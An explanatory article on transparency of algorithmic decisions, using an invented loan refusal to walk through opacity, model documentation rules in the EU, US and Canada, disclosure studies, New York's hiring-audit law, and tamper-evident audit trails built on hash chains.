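# Transparency of algorithmic decisions: black-box models, audit trails and the use of AI to monitor AI

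## What makes an algorithmic decision transparent or opaque

Algorithmic transparency means that people who need information about an automated decision system can get it in a form they can use. It matters when organisations use software to make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, or whose benefit claim goes to a fraud investigator. Much of this software is a black box, meaning that whoever asks about a decision can see the inputs and outputs but not how the software got from one to the other. Organisations have responded by keeping records that let them reconstruct decisions later, producing explanations of systems too complex to read, and, more recently, using AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

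The running example is a loan application to an invented lender. The lender's software scores the application 0.38, and the lender refuses the loan because it requires at least 0.50. The applicant has missed two payments and has a high debt ratio, meaning that repayments on existing debts take up much of their income.

The software is a model, a mathematical function that turns facts about an applicant into a number. Each fact, such as the debt ratio or the number of missed payments, is called a feature. The firm that built the model trained it on records of past loans, using a procedure that adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs matched, as closely as possible, who had repaid and who had not. The output is a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a higher predicted chance of repayment. The lender, rather than the training procedure, set the cut-off of 0.50, called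 the threshold, by weighing losses on bad loans against profit on good ones. If it had chosen 0.35, the same applicant with the same score would have received the loan.

Several parties therefore contributed to the refusal. A credit bureau supplied the two missed payments, possibly from the file of someone with the same name. The model's provider (the organisation that develops it) chose the past loans used for training. The lender, as deployer (the organisation that uses it), set the threshold, and a loan officer, who may or may not have had real power to overrule the result, confirmed it. Even a flawless account of the model would not reveal a mistake in the credit file.

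Lenders themselves often see little of the supply chain behind their AI systems. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat customers, surveyed 196 firms and published the results in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers accounted for 53% of high-materiality AI systems, the ones that matter most to a firm. It also reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, compared with 24% for bought-in systems, where most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings come from 105 full responses and describe only the participants. The findings are consistent with the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence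 Consortium minutes* (2026), in which members of an industry group told the central bank in February that vendors change their models, often at short notice, and that firms have limited control over these changes.

### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity that people often confuse. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is a lack of the technical training needed to read the code, even when it is available. The third is complexity that even trained people cannot follow, because a model fits itself to large amounts of data in a way that does not match how humans reason.

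Suppose the lender's model started every applicant at 0.80, then subtracted 0.22 for a high debt ratio and 0.10 for each missed payment. An applicant with a high debt ratio and two missed payments would score 0.80 − 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.38, and anyone could see how each factor contributed to the refusal. In many trained models, however, the effect of a missed payment may depend on the debt ratio, the age of the account, or both. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples of features that could interact in this way. An engineer can therefore recompute the score exactly and still be unable to explain the refusal in a sentence.

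Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. Disclosure, whether voluntary or required by law, addresses secrecy, but most loan applicants would not understand a lender's published source code. Applicants without technical training need a plain-language explanation or an adviser who can read the technical one. If the model itself is complex, the options are to replace it with a simpler one, use a method that approximates what it does, or test its behavior systematically.

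Experts disagree about how much complexity has to be accepted. In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), the law professors Cofone and Strandburg stress that the decision-maker chooses the type of model, and that choosing a more readable one often loses little accuracy. By contrast, participants from banks and insurers in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) said that understanding how inputs map to outputs was not tenable, or not fully effective, for increasingly complex models. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because readable alternatives usually exist for loan scoring but not for most of the newest systems that firms are buying.

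Those newer systems rest on language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Repeating the prediction many times produces an answer, a summary or a computer program. A language model computes its predictions using billions of internal numbers, and there is no short list of named features to consult. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database or an email account, and run in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. An agent at the lender might request payslips, check them against bank statements and draft the refusal letter, leaving dozens of small steps to account for instead of one score. Most agents make recommendations to a human, who decides. In the British survey, Lewis Silkin notes, 80% of respondents had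 deployed agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy.

### Transparency and the terms around it

Transparency, explainability and interpretability are often used as near-synonyms. The American standards agency NIST distinguishes them in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision. There, transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability concerns "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why", including what the result means to the person using it. For the refused applicant, what happened is that the model gave a score of 0.38 and the lender required 0.50. Explaining how means describing the mechanism that turned the features into 0.38. The reason why, in terms a person can use, might be that existing debts already take up too much of the applicant's income. Many machine-learning researchers instead call a model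 interpretable if a person can read it directly, like the plain sum above, and use "explainability" only for accounts produced afterwards for a model nobody can read.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version, settings and people produced a given decision. It depends on records, not on understanding how the model works. A lender may know which credit file, model version and officer were involved in a decision without knowing why the model returned a score of 0.38. A lender that understands its model thoroughly may still have kept no log of which version ran that day.

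An audit examines a system, or its records, against some standard. Oversight is a looser term, and laws that require "human oversight" seldom define it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) propose distinguishing it from control. On their account, control operates before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or create incentives against future ones. A rule that blocks automatic approvals above a certain sum is control, while a reviewer who hears appeals against refusals provides oversight. The loan officer exercises control if they can understand the case and have the time and authority to depart from the score. If the job is to click "confirm", the human presence is what Manheim and Homewood call a "veneer". They also hold that oversight depends on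 understanding, since a reviewer who cannot recognise an error in the record will not find it.

A lender can publish its whole model, including the code and parameters, and the model will still be a black box if it is too complex for anyone to follow. Outsiders can audit it, for example by feeding in ten thousand invented applicants who differ only in their postcode and checking whether the scores change. But publication does not directly help the applicant. It also does not make past decisions traceable, because the published files contain neither the data the lender held about the applicant nor the threshold it used when it made the decision.

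A lender might use a scorecard of five rules that fits on a single page but show it to no one outside the company. Staff can easily read it and explain any refusal, but to the applicant it is as opaque as a highly complex model. The lender could fix this by sharing the scorecard. Some real systems come close to this example. New York City assigns pupils to schools by combining priority rules with random lottery numbers, in a process that officials do not disclose to parents, according to Cofone and Strandburg. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, found that the fraud-scoring systems of European welfare states ranged from complex machine learning to crude spreadsheets, and that authorities had typically resisted calls for transparency about them.

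### Who needs to know what

Transparency means information that a particular person can use, so how much is enough depends on the person. The applicant needs to know that a model played a part, which facts counted against them, whether those facts are correct, and what they can do next. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises similar guidance from the FCA, under which customers should understand when a firm uses AI, in what role and with what limitations, and what options they have if something goes wrong, even if the firm cannot explain a complex system in technical detail. The Alan Turing Institute adds that people should be given the name of someone to contact for a human review.

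The lender has to know what data the provider trained the model on, where it performs badly, and when it changes. A regulator has less use for any single refusal than for the pattern across thousands. It needs to know how often the system errs, for which groups, and who approved its use. The provider's developers need the lender to report which loans went unpaid, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the model works on that lender's customers.

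### The case for secrecy, and the reply

Organisations that withhold information usually give one of two reasons. The first is gaming, where people who know the criteria manipulate them. The second is trade secrecy, since a firm that has paid to develop a model will lose its investment if competitors can copy it. Either can happen, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that these reasons justify withholding far less than organisations claim.

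They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions are all met. The model must be an imperfect proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know. The disclosure must concern features that people can change. The change must be easy enough to be worthwhile, and it must raise the score without making the person more deserving of a good result. The refused applicant cannot undo two missed payments, so telling them that missed payments count is harmless. Paying off debt raises the score but also makes the applicant a better risk, which the lender should welcome. Moving a balance onto a relative's credit card for the week of the application would meet all four conditions. The lender therefore has a reason to withhold the day on which it measures debt, but no reason to hide that debt matters. A lender that says its model is too complex to explain also weakens its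 claim that explaining it would lead to gaming, because applicants will struggle to manipulate a model that nobody can follow.

The case for trade secrecy depends on who builds the model and how it is sold. A public agency that builds its own model has no investment to recover from a market, and a vendor that builds one to order recovers its costs through the contract. The case is strongest for off-the-shelf commercial products, such as a credit model licensed to many lenders. Even there, the usual limits on trade secrets have little effect. The law lets competitors reverse-engineer a product or develop it independently, but a scoring model's results are scattered among thousands of applicants, and the data behind it often belong to a single firm.

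Most of their argument concerns motive. They treat the decision-maker as an agent, in the economic sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, and the public as the principal whose interests the agent should serve. Agents whom nobody can observe may put too little effort into accuracy, or work only on avoiding the errors that attract blame. A lender has this incentive because unpaid loans appear in its accounts, while reliable borrowers it wrongly refused do not. Secrecy hides such choices, whatever reason the organisation gives for it. They reason from incentives and do not measure how often organisations cite gaming or trade secrecy in bad faith.

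A Swedish case shows this pattern. In 2021 Lighthouse Reports (2024) began asking Sweden's Social Insurance Agency about a model that flagged parents claiming benefits for the care of sick children. The agency refused nearly every request, including one for figures it had already published in its annual reports, saying that disclosure would help fraudsters escape detection. The reporters then obtained a dataset of more than 6,000 people whom the model had flagged in 2017. Women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education were over-represented, and members of these groups who had done nothing wrong were more likely than others to be flagged. The agency denied wrongdoing. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, it never explained how publishing fairness results for traits that claimants cannot control would help anyone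 evade a check. Under the four conditions, publishing those results could not have helped. The agency took the model out of use while the data protection authority was inspecting it. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it did so to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law.

Cofone and Strandburg propose varying disclosure by audience. They concede that secrecy is sometimes the best society can do with a moderately accurate model, because a model that is both accurate and hard to game would cost too much. An organisation can show its code to a regulator, to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement, or to a court under a protective order. The public should get the system's "error profile": how often it errs in each direction, both overall and for significant groups. Nobody can use an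 error rate to game the system or build a rival product, and an organisation with a lopsided profile would have to justify itself or disclose more.

That plan has a gap when applied to lending. The lender learns which approved borrowers failed to repay, but never learns which refused applicants would have repaid, so half of its error profile is missing. The plan calls for best-practice approximations because organisations can often compute error rates only from the data they have. To estimate the missing half, a lender could approve a small random share of applicants who score below 0.50 and see how many repay, though some of those loans would go bad.

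## Documenting data and models

The lender's model learned only from past applicants who had been approved, and nobody could discover this by examining the finished model. The people who assembled the data know it, but unless they write it down, the knowledge is lost when they leave. Documentation here means the written description of a model and its data that the provider and deployer prepare before the system goes into use. It does not include the logs that the system produces while running.

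A short record for the lender's model might look like this (every entry is invented):

| Item | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Where did the examples come from? | 120,000 personal loans from four lenders, 2020 to 2022, joined to credit-bureau files |
| Licence | May the provider use the data for this purpose? | Contracts allow credit modelling; the bureau's licence bars any use in hiring |
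| Selection | Which cases are missing by choice? | No loans under £1,000; none with less than 24 months of history |
| Cleaning | What did someone alter? | The median income for the occupation replaces 3,100 missing incomes |
| Labelling | What counts as the right answer? | "Repaid" means no payment more than 90 days late in the first 24 months |
| Known gaps | Whom do the data describe badly? | No refused applicants; few borrowers under 25 |
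| Versions | Which data and which model are these? | Dataset of January 2025; model 3.2 |
| Training settings | Could someone build the same model again? | 400 decision trees, at most four questions deep; random seed 17 |
| Test results by group | How often is the model wrong, and about whom? | With a threshold of 0.50, it turns away 15% of borrowers who repaid, and 30% of those under 25 |
| Intended use | What is the model for, and what is it not for? | Unsecured personal loans up to £25,000; not mortgages or business loans |
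| Approval | Who accepted the remaining risks, and when? | Head of credit risk, 14 March 2025; a loan officer must review every refusal of an applicant under 25 |

Some of these entries are choices that another team could reasonably have made differently. A borrower who once paid 60 days late counts as having repaid under the 90-day rule but would count as a failure under a 30-day rule, and the model would then learn to give similar people lower scores. Anyone who sees only the scores cannot tell which rule the provider chose.

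The training settings matter to anyone who has to rebuild the model, for instance during a dispute. This model adds up the results of 400 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training, so that the same data, software and settings should produce the same model.

The provider should report test results by group because an average can hide a high error rate in one of them. Suppose it held back 20,000 loans for testing, and 18,000 of those borrowers repaid. The model scored 2,700 of the 18,000 below the threshold of 0.50, which is 15%. Only 800 of the people who repaid were under 25, but 240 of them, or 30%, scored below the threshold. Leaving out the young borrowers would lower the overall rate only to 14.3%, so their higher error rate barely affects the average. The figures also depend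 on the threshold. A lender that raises it to 0.60 will turn away more people who would have repaid, and the provider's table will no longer describe the lender's decisions.

If the refused applicant is 23, the record gives the loan officer a written reason to look beyond the score.

### Datasheets and model cards

Two formats shaped most later practice. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard set of questions: why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. The idea came from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results.

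Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others followed with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and covers its intended uses, the data behind it and its measured performance. The paper's main innovation was to have developers report results by group and by combinations of groups. One of its example cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. An overall figure, or separate figures for age and sex, would have shown this less clearly.

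In the lender's record, the entries from origin to known gaps belong on a datasheet, and most of the others belong on a model card. Keeping the two documents separate is practical because many models may use the same dataset, and a model may also use many datasets.

Both formats describe a single point in time. Suppose that six months after the approval, the credit bureau starts reporting missed phone bills alongside missed loan payments. Model 3.2 has not changed, and its card still describes the March 2025 tests accurately. But in the simple version of the model, where each missed payment lowers the score by 0.10, someone with two unpaid phone bills now falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and is refused the loan. The version number and date let a reader see that the card is old, but detecting that conditions have changed since the tests requires monitoring after release.

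The model card for a language model describes the model as its provider released it. The card cannot cover the instructions the lender wrote for its loan agent, the databases the agent can search, or the emails it can send, so the lender needs its own record of the assembled system.

### What European law will require

Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires a much fuller version of this record for "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses that can seriously affect people's safety or rights. The category includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud, as the industry body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The provider must draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page.

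The minimum contents are on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, and the influence of the earlier formats is visible there. The annex asks for "datasheets" covering where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. It also asks for accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The lender's table would not be enough. Annex IV also requires the provider to describe:

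- what the system optimises for, and the trade-offs behind the design
- the risk-management system and the cybersecurity measures
- what human overseers need in order to interpret the output
- test logs, with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- changes over the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it after release

The last of these and the duty to keep the file up to date partly fix the weakness of a one-off card. However, Annex IV does not mention data licences, so a provider could complete the file without recording whether it had permission to use the data.

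*Article 18*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. For a model that goes on sale in March 2028, the duty ends in March 2038, even if some lenders are still using it. Providers that are financial institutions keep the file with the records that financial services law already requires.

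Under the Act, the file is meant for regulators and notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some systems before sale. Article 11 gives the refused applicant no right to see it. A discrimination watchdog may be able to, because the amended Act lets bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain documentation they need for their work through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

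None of this binds the lender's provider yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out that duties on providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, stayed on their original timetable.

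The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. A stand-alone system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The regulation's preamble extends this to further copies of the same system. A provider that sells its first copy in November 2027 could therefore still be selling the same design in 2029 without an Annex IV file. The preamble does not settle whether retraining on fresh data counts as a change of design, which matters a great deal for credit models because providers retrain them from time to time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

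The Commission must draw up a simplified documentation form for smaller firms, and notified bodies must accept it. The concession now also covers "small mid-cap" companies, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms that exceed the small-business limits but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Many specialist credit-model vendors would fit that description.

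Another amendment concerns firms that build on someone else's system. If a lender turns a general-purpose AI tool into a credit scorer, the lender legally becomes the provider and is responsible for the documentation. The original provider must then give the lender the technical information it needs, including known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The original provider can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms, so a lender should check for one before it starts building.

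In the meantime, firms can follow ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) for their internal processes. It became a European standard in March 2026 and includes requirements for creating, updating and controlling documents. It applies to how an organisation manages AI, so a firm can conform to it and still keep a poor record for a particular model.

### Bank rules in the United States and Canada

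Banks were documenting their models long before the AI Act was drafted. In the United States, the main text was SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its assumptions and its limits.

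On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). They cut the passage on documentation to two sentences, which state that adequate documentation helps a bank manage model risk, keep operations running and track recommendations and exceptions. The agencies now describe an inventory of models as "common industry practice" and leave its contents largely to the bank.

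SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. An examiner who finds sparse documentation can criticize the bank only by connecting it to a breach of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice. The agencies present this as tailoring the effort to the risk. That has some merit, since a small bank with a few simple models gains little from procedures written for a global one. But it also makes documentation easier to neglect, because the benefits tend to appear only after something has gone wrong.

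The scope is also narrower than the word "model" suggests. If the lender were a large American bank, its scoring model would be covered, but a one-page scorecard of fixed rules might not be, because the definition excludes rule-based processes with no underlying statistical or economic theory. The agent that checks payslips would also fall outside the scope, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves suitable controls to each bank's own risk management. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

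Canada is moving towards more detail. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal regulator of banks and insurers, published *Guideline E-23* (2025) in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It replaces a 2017 guideline that covered only deposit-taking institutions (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management*). The new guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions and expressly includes AI and machine learning.

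An institution should record at least six things for every model it identifies: an identifier, a name and description, a risk rating, the owner, the developer, and whether the model was built in-house or came from a vendor. For models with more than negligible risk, OSFI adds eleven fields, including the version, data sources, approved uses, limitations, and the names of the reviewer and approver. The fields for monitoring status and next review date are useful additions to the older formats because someone has to revisit the record to keep them current.

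The two regulators also differ over vendors that do not disclose their methods. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code or data behind a purchased model, and advises it to learn what it can about the design and to test the results. During OSFI's consultation, firms asked what to do about vendors unwilling to share enough documentation. OSFI made no exception for these cases and left each institution responsible for getting what it needs. A vendor's refusal is therefore a reason for a Canadian lender to reconsider the purchase. If enough customers have to ask for documentation, vendors could become willing to provide more.

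Bank rules can miss harm to applicants. Both regulators define model risk as the risk of harm, mainly financial, to the institution. A model that wrongly rejects 30% of good borrowers under 25 costs the lender a little profit and may otherwise look sound. OSFI counts customer impact towards a model's risk rating and warns about bias in data, but neither its list of fields nor the American guidance calls for test results by group, whereas Annex IV does.

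### How much organisations disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest regular measurement of transparency, scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt to their own products. It used 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company either disclosed adequately or did not. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. This omission undermines those results, because a model can do well on questions it has already seen.

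The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and part of the sharp fall in 2025 comes from changes in measurement. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the indicators. The rise in 2024 came largely from a new procedure in which companies submitted reports containing information they had not published before. There was also some real decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained among the top three.

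A company's score also depends on whether it writes its own report. Seven companies did so for the 2025 edition, and they scored considerably higher than the six for which Wan and colleagues gathered public information. Three of the four companies that sell mainly to businesses took the top places, perhaps because business customers ask for documents before they sign. The scores also reflect a single point in time. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 among the models assessed, and newer models have since replaced both.

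Many of the models that people share freely online have no documentation at all. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Fewer than half of the models there had a card, although those with one accounted for about 90% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had the training section filled in, but only about 17% had the section on limitations filled in and about 15% the one on evaluation, the sections a lender would most need. The site hosts many experiments and hobby projects, so these rates probably understate how much commercial vendors document. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models without them and found a moderate association with more downloads, which suggests that good documentation may benefit providers.

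A completed entry can also be wrong. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Shayne Longpre and a team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their creators and compared the original licences with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did show were wrong, often more permissive than the creator intended. A developer who relied on an incorrect listing could unknowingly break the original licence.

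### New York City's hiring law and the meaning of a missing document

The studies so far mostly measured voluntary disclosure, but New York City's Local Law 144 makes disclosure compulsory. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to obtain an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

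Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision and leaves employers to judge whether theirs do. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its recruiters' involvement takes the tool out of scope, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers called "null compliance". Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They similarly found that the law's vague definitions had left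 vendors, employers and auditors to decide what the law meant in practice, and that auditors struggled to get the data they needed.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, had access to the files of the city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces Local Law 144. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published in December 2025, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied heavily on complaints but had received only two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. Candidates are also poorly placed to complain, because a person who never received a notice may not know that a tool was involved.

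A missing document is therefore weak evidence about the model, which may be accurate and fair. The organisation may also hold a complete file that it has chosen not to publish. But outsiders cannot check the organisation's claims without the document, and if competitors publish theirs, an unexplained gap is a fair reason to ask questions. A document missing inside the organisation is more significant. If the lender's own staff cannot find test results by group, they have no basis for telling the loan officer or a regulator that the model works equally well for everyone, even if it does.

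The absence of a document is also a breach if someone had a duty to show it to whoever is looking for it. From December 2027, a regulator that asks for the Annex IV file on a credit model covered by the new rules and receives nothing will have found a violation without testing the model's scores. Article 11 does not require anyone to publish the file, so a refused applicant who cannot find it on the lender's website has not found a violation of that article.

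## Audit trails of systems in use

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what happened when a system was used and of the approvals behind it, built so that anyone checking it can detect later changes. To work out what happened to one loan application, a reviewer needs records from the day of the decision that show which model version produced the score, what the credit file contained at that moment, which threshold applied, and what the loan officer did. A reviewer can't work this out from the provider's documentation, which gives model 3.2's error rate for borrowers under 25.

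Most software already keeps an activity log, a list of what the program did, which engineers use to find faults. The lender's log might contain the line "14:02:11, score request completed in 85 milliseconds". This line helps if the server is slow, but it omits the score and the model version, and an administrator could delete it without leaving a trace. An audit trail is harder to alter unnoticed, and it also covers human decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines it as a record that links technical events to approvals, waivers and the people responsible for them.

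A record of the whole decision also includes what the loan officer saw and why they agreed with the model. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive recording, which software does automatically, from active recording, which needs a person to supply something the software cannot detect. The lender's system can passively record that the officer clicked "confirm", but it can record the reason only if the officer writes one down. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns that organisations tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends evidence that names the reviewer and states what that person had authority to decide, what should have triggered an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

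### The log entry for the refused loan

Ojewale and colleagues propose a common set of fields for every event. For the refused loan, the entry might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Entry | Use in a later dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | 4417 | A missing number reveals a gap |
| Time | 9 June 2025, 14:02:11 UTC | Places the event before or after any change to the system |
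| System | Personal loan scoring | Separates this system from the lender's others |
| Actor | Scoring service, for application 2091 | Distinguishes software from staff |
| Event type | Score returned, refusal proposed | Lets an auditor pick out all refusals |
| Model | Version 3.2 | Leads to the right documentation and test results |
| Dataset | January 2025 | Leads to the known gaps in the training data |
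| Deployment | Website, configuration 12 | Identifies the settings in force |
| Details: inputs | High debt ratio; two missed payments; link to a saved copy of the credit file | Lets someone check the facts |
| Details: result | Score 0.38; threshold 0.50 | Lets someone check the outcome |
| Previous hash | 7c1e… | Ties this entry to entry 4416 |
| Current hash | e90b… | Reveals changes to this entry |
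| Signature | Made with the scoring service's key | Identifies which system wrote the entry |

The saved copy of the credit file matters because the credit bureau may later correct its records. If the lender kept only a link to the live file, someone investigating in December might find no missed payments and be unable to explain the refusal.

The officer's review needs a separate entry in the audit trail. Suppose the entry records that officer 52 opened the case at 14:20:05 and confirmed the refusal at 14:20:45, without leaving a comment. It also records that the screen displayed the score, the threshold and two reasons (the high debt ratio and the missed payments), but not the credit file. If the missed payments turn out to belong to someone with the same name, this entry shows that the officer had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake. Without it, the lender could prove only that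 a human had confirmed the refusal.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length. The same data always give the same hash, and with a good function even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(entry(i), h(i−1))

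H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash of entry i. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain begins from a fixed starting value.

In a toy version that can be worked by hand, each entry is one number: 38 for the score of 0.38, 40 for the seconds the officer spent on the case, and 21 for the reason code on the refusal letter. To get each hash, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. The starting value is 13. The two right-hand columns show the results if someone changes the score to 0.28.

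| Entry | Original calculation | Hash | Calculation after the change | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 × 13 + 38 = 129 | 29 | 7 × 13 + 28 = 119 | 19 |
| Review | 7 × 29 + 40 = 243 | 43 | 7 × 19 + 40 = 173 | 73 |
| Letter | 7 × 43 + 21 = 322 | 22 | 7 × 73 + 21 = 532 | 32 |

Suppose an employee changes 38 to 28 in the stored log to make the refusal look more clear-cut. An auditor who recomputes the first hash gets 19, but the log contains 29. The employee could overwrite the 29 with 19, but then the second entry would fail the check, because its hash should be 73 and the log contains 43. Correcting the second hash moves the mismatch to the third entry. To hide one change, the employee has to replace every hash from that entry to the end of the log.

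The toy function is far too weak for real use because an entry of 138 would also give a first hash of 29, so someone could replace 38 with 138 unnoticed. Many systems use SHA-256, a standard function that produces hashes 256 binary digits long. There is no publicly known practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

An employee who controls the whole log can still hide the change by updating the hashes to 19, 73 and 32, which makes the chain consistent again. Only a copy of the old final hash, kept where the employee cannot reach it, would expose this. The lender might send its latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. The auditor cannot learn anything about the applicant from the number 22, but any later version of the log that does not produce 22 at that point must have changed. Entries made since the last hash was sent can still be rewritten, so sending hashes more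 often gives better protection.

The outside copy also protects the end of the log. Deleting the third entry leaves the hashes 29 and 43, which form a valid chain of two, so replaying the chain reveals the deletion only if the auditor already knows the final hash or the number of entries. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but for truncation this is true only under that condition.

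Hashing cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If a manager phones the loan officer and tells them to refuse everyone from a certain postcode, the hash chain will be intact even though the log omits the instruction. Hashing also can't detect entries that were false when they were logged. If the officer opened a case and then left the desk, the log will still show 40 seconds of "review". The lender can catch some of these problems by comparing the trail with records that someone else keeps. For example, if the credit bureau bills it for 1,000 searches in a week but the log contains only 990 scoring events, the ten extra searches need explaining.

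### Following a model through its life

The refusal in June depended on decisions people had made months earlier, including the choice of training data, the approval of version 3.2 and the threshold of 0.50. The framework of Ojewale and colleagues covers such decisions, from the original training and the choice of a base model through its adaptation, testing and deployment to the monitoring and incidents that follow. They designed it for language models, but most of it would suit the lender's scoring model too.

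At each stage, software automatically logs technical events, such as the end of a training run or a change of settings. People add governance records: approvals, waivers of a normal control for a limited time or purpose, and attestations (statements such as "the licence permits this use"). The technical and governance records share identifiers, so an auditor can put them on one timeline. An organisation can also set rules for its own sector, such as requiring approval before any deployment. An auditor could then easily spot a model that went live on Monday with an approval dated that Wednesday.

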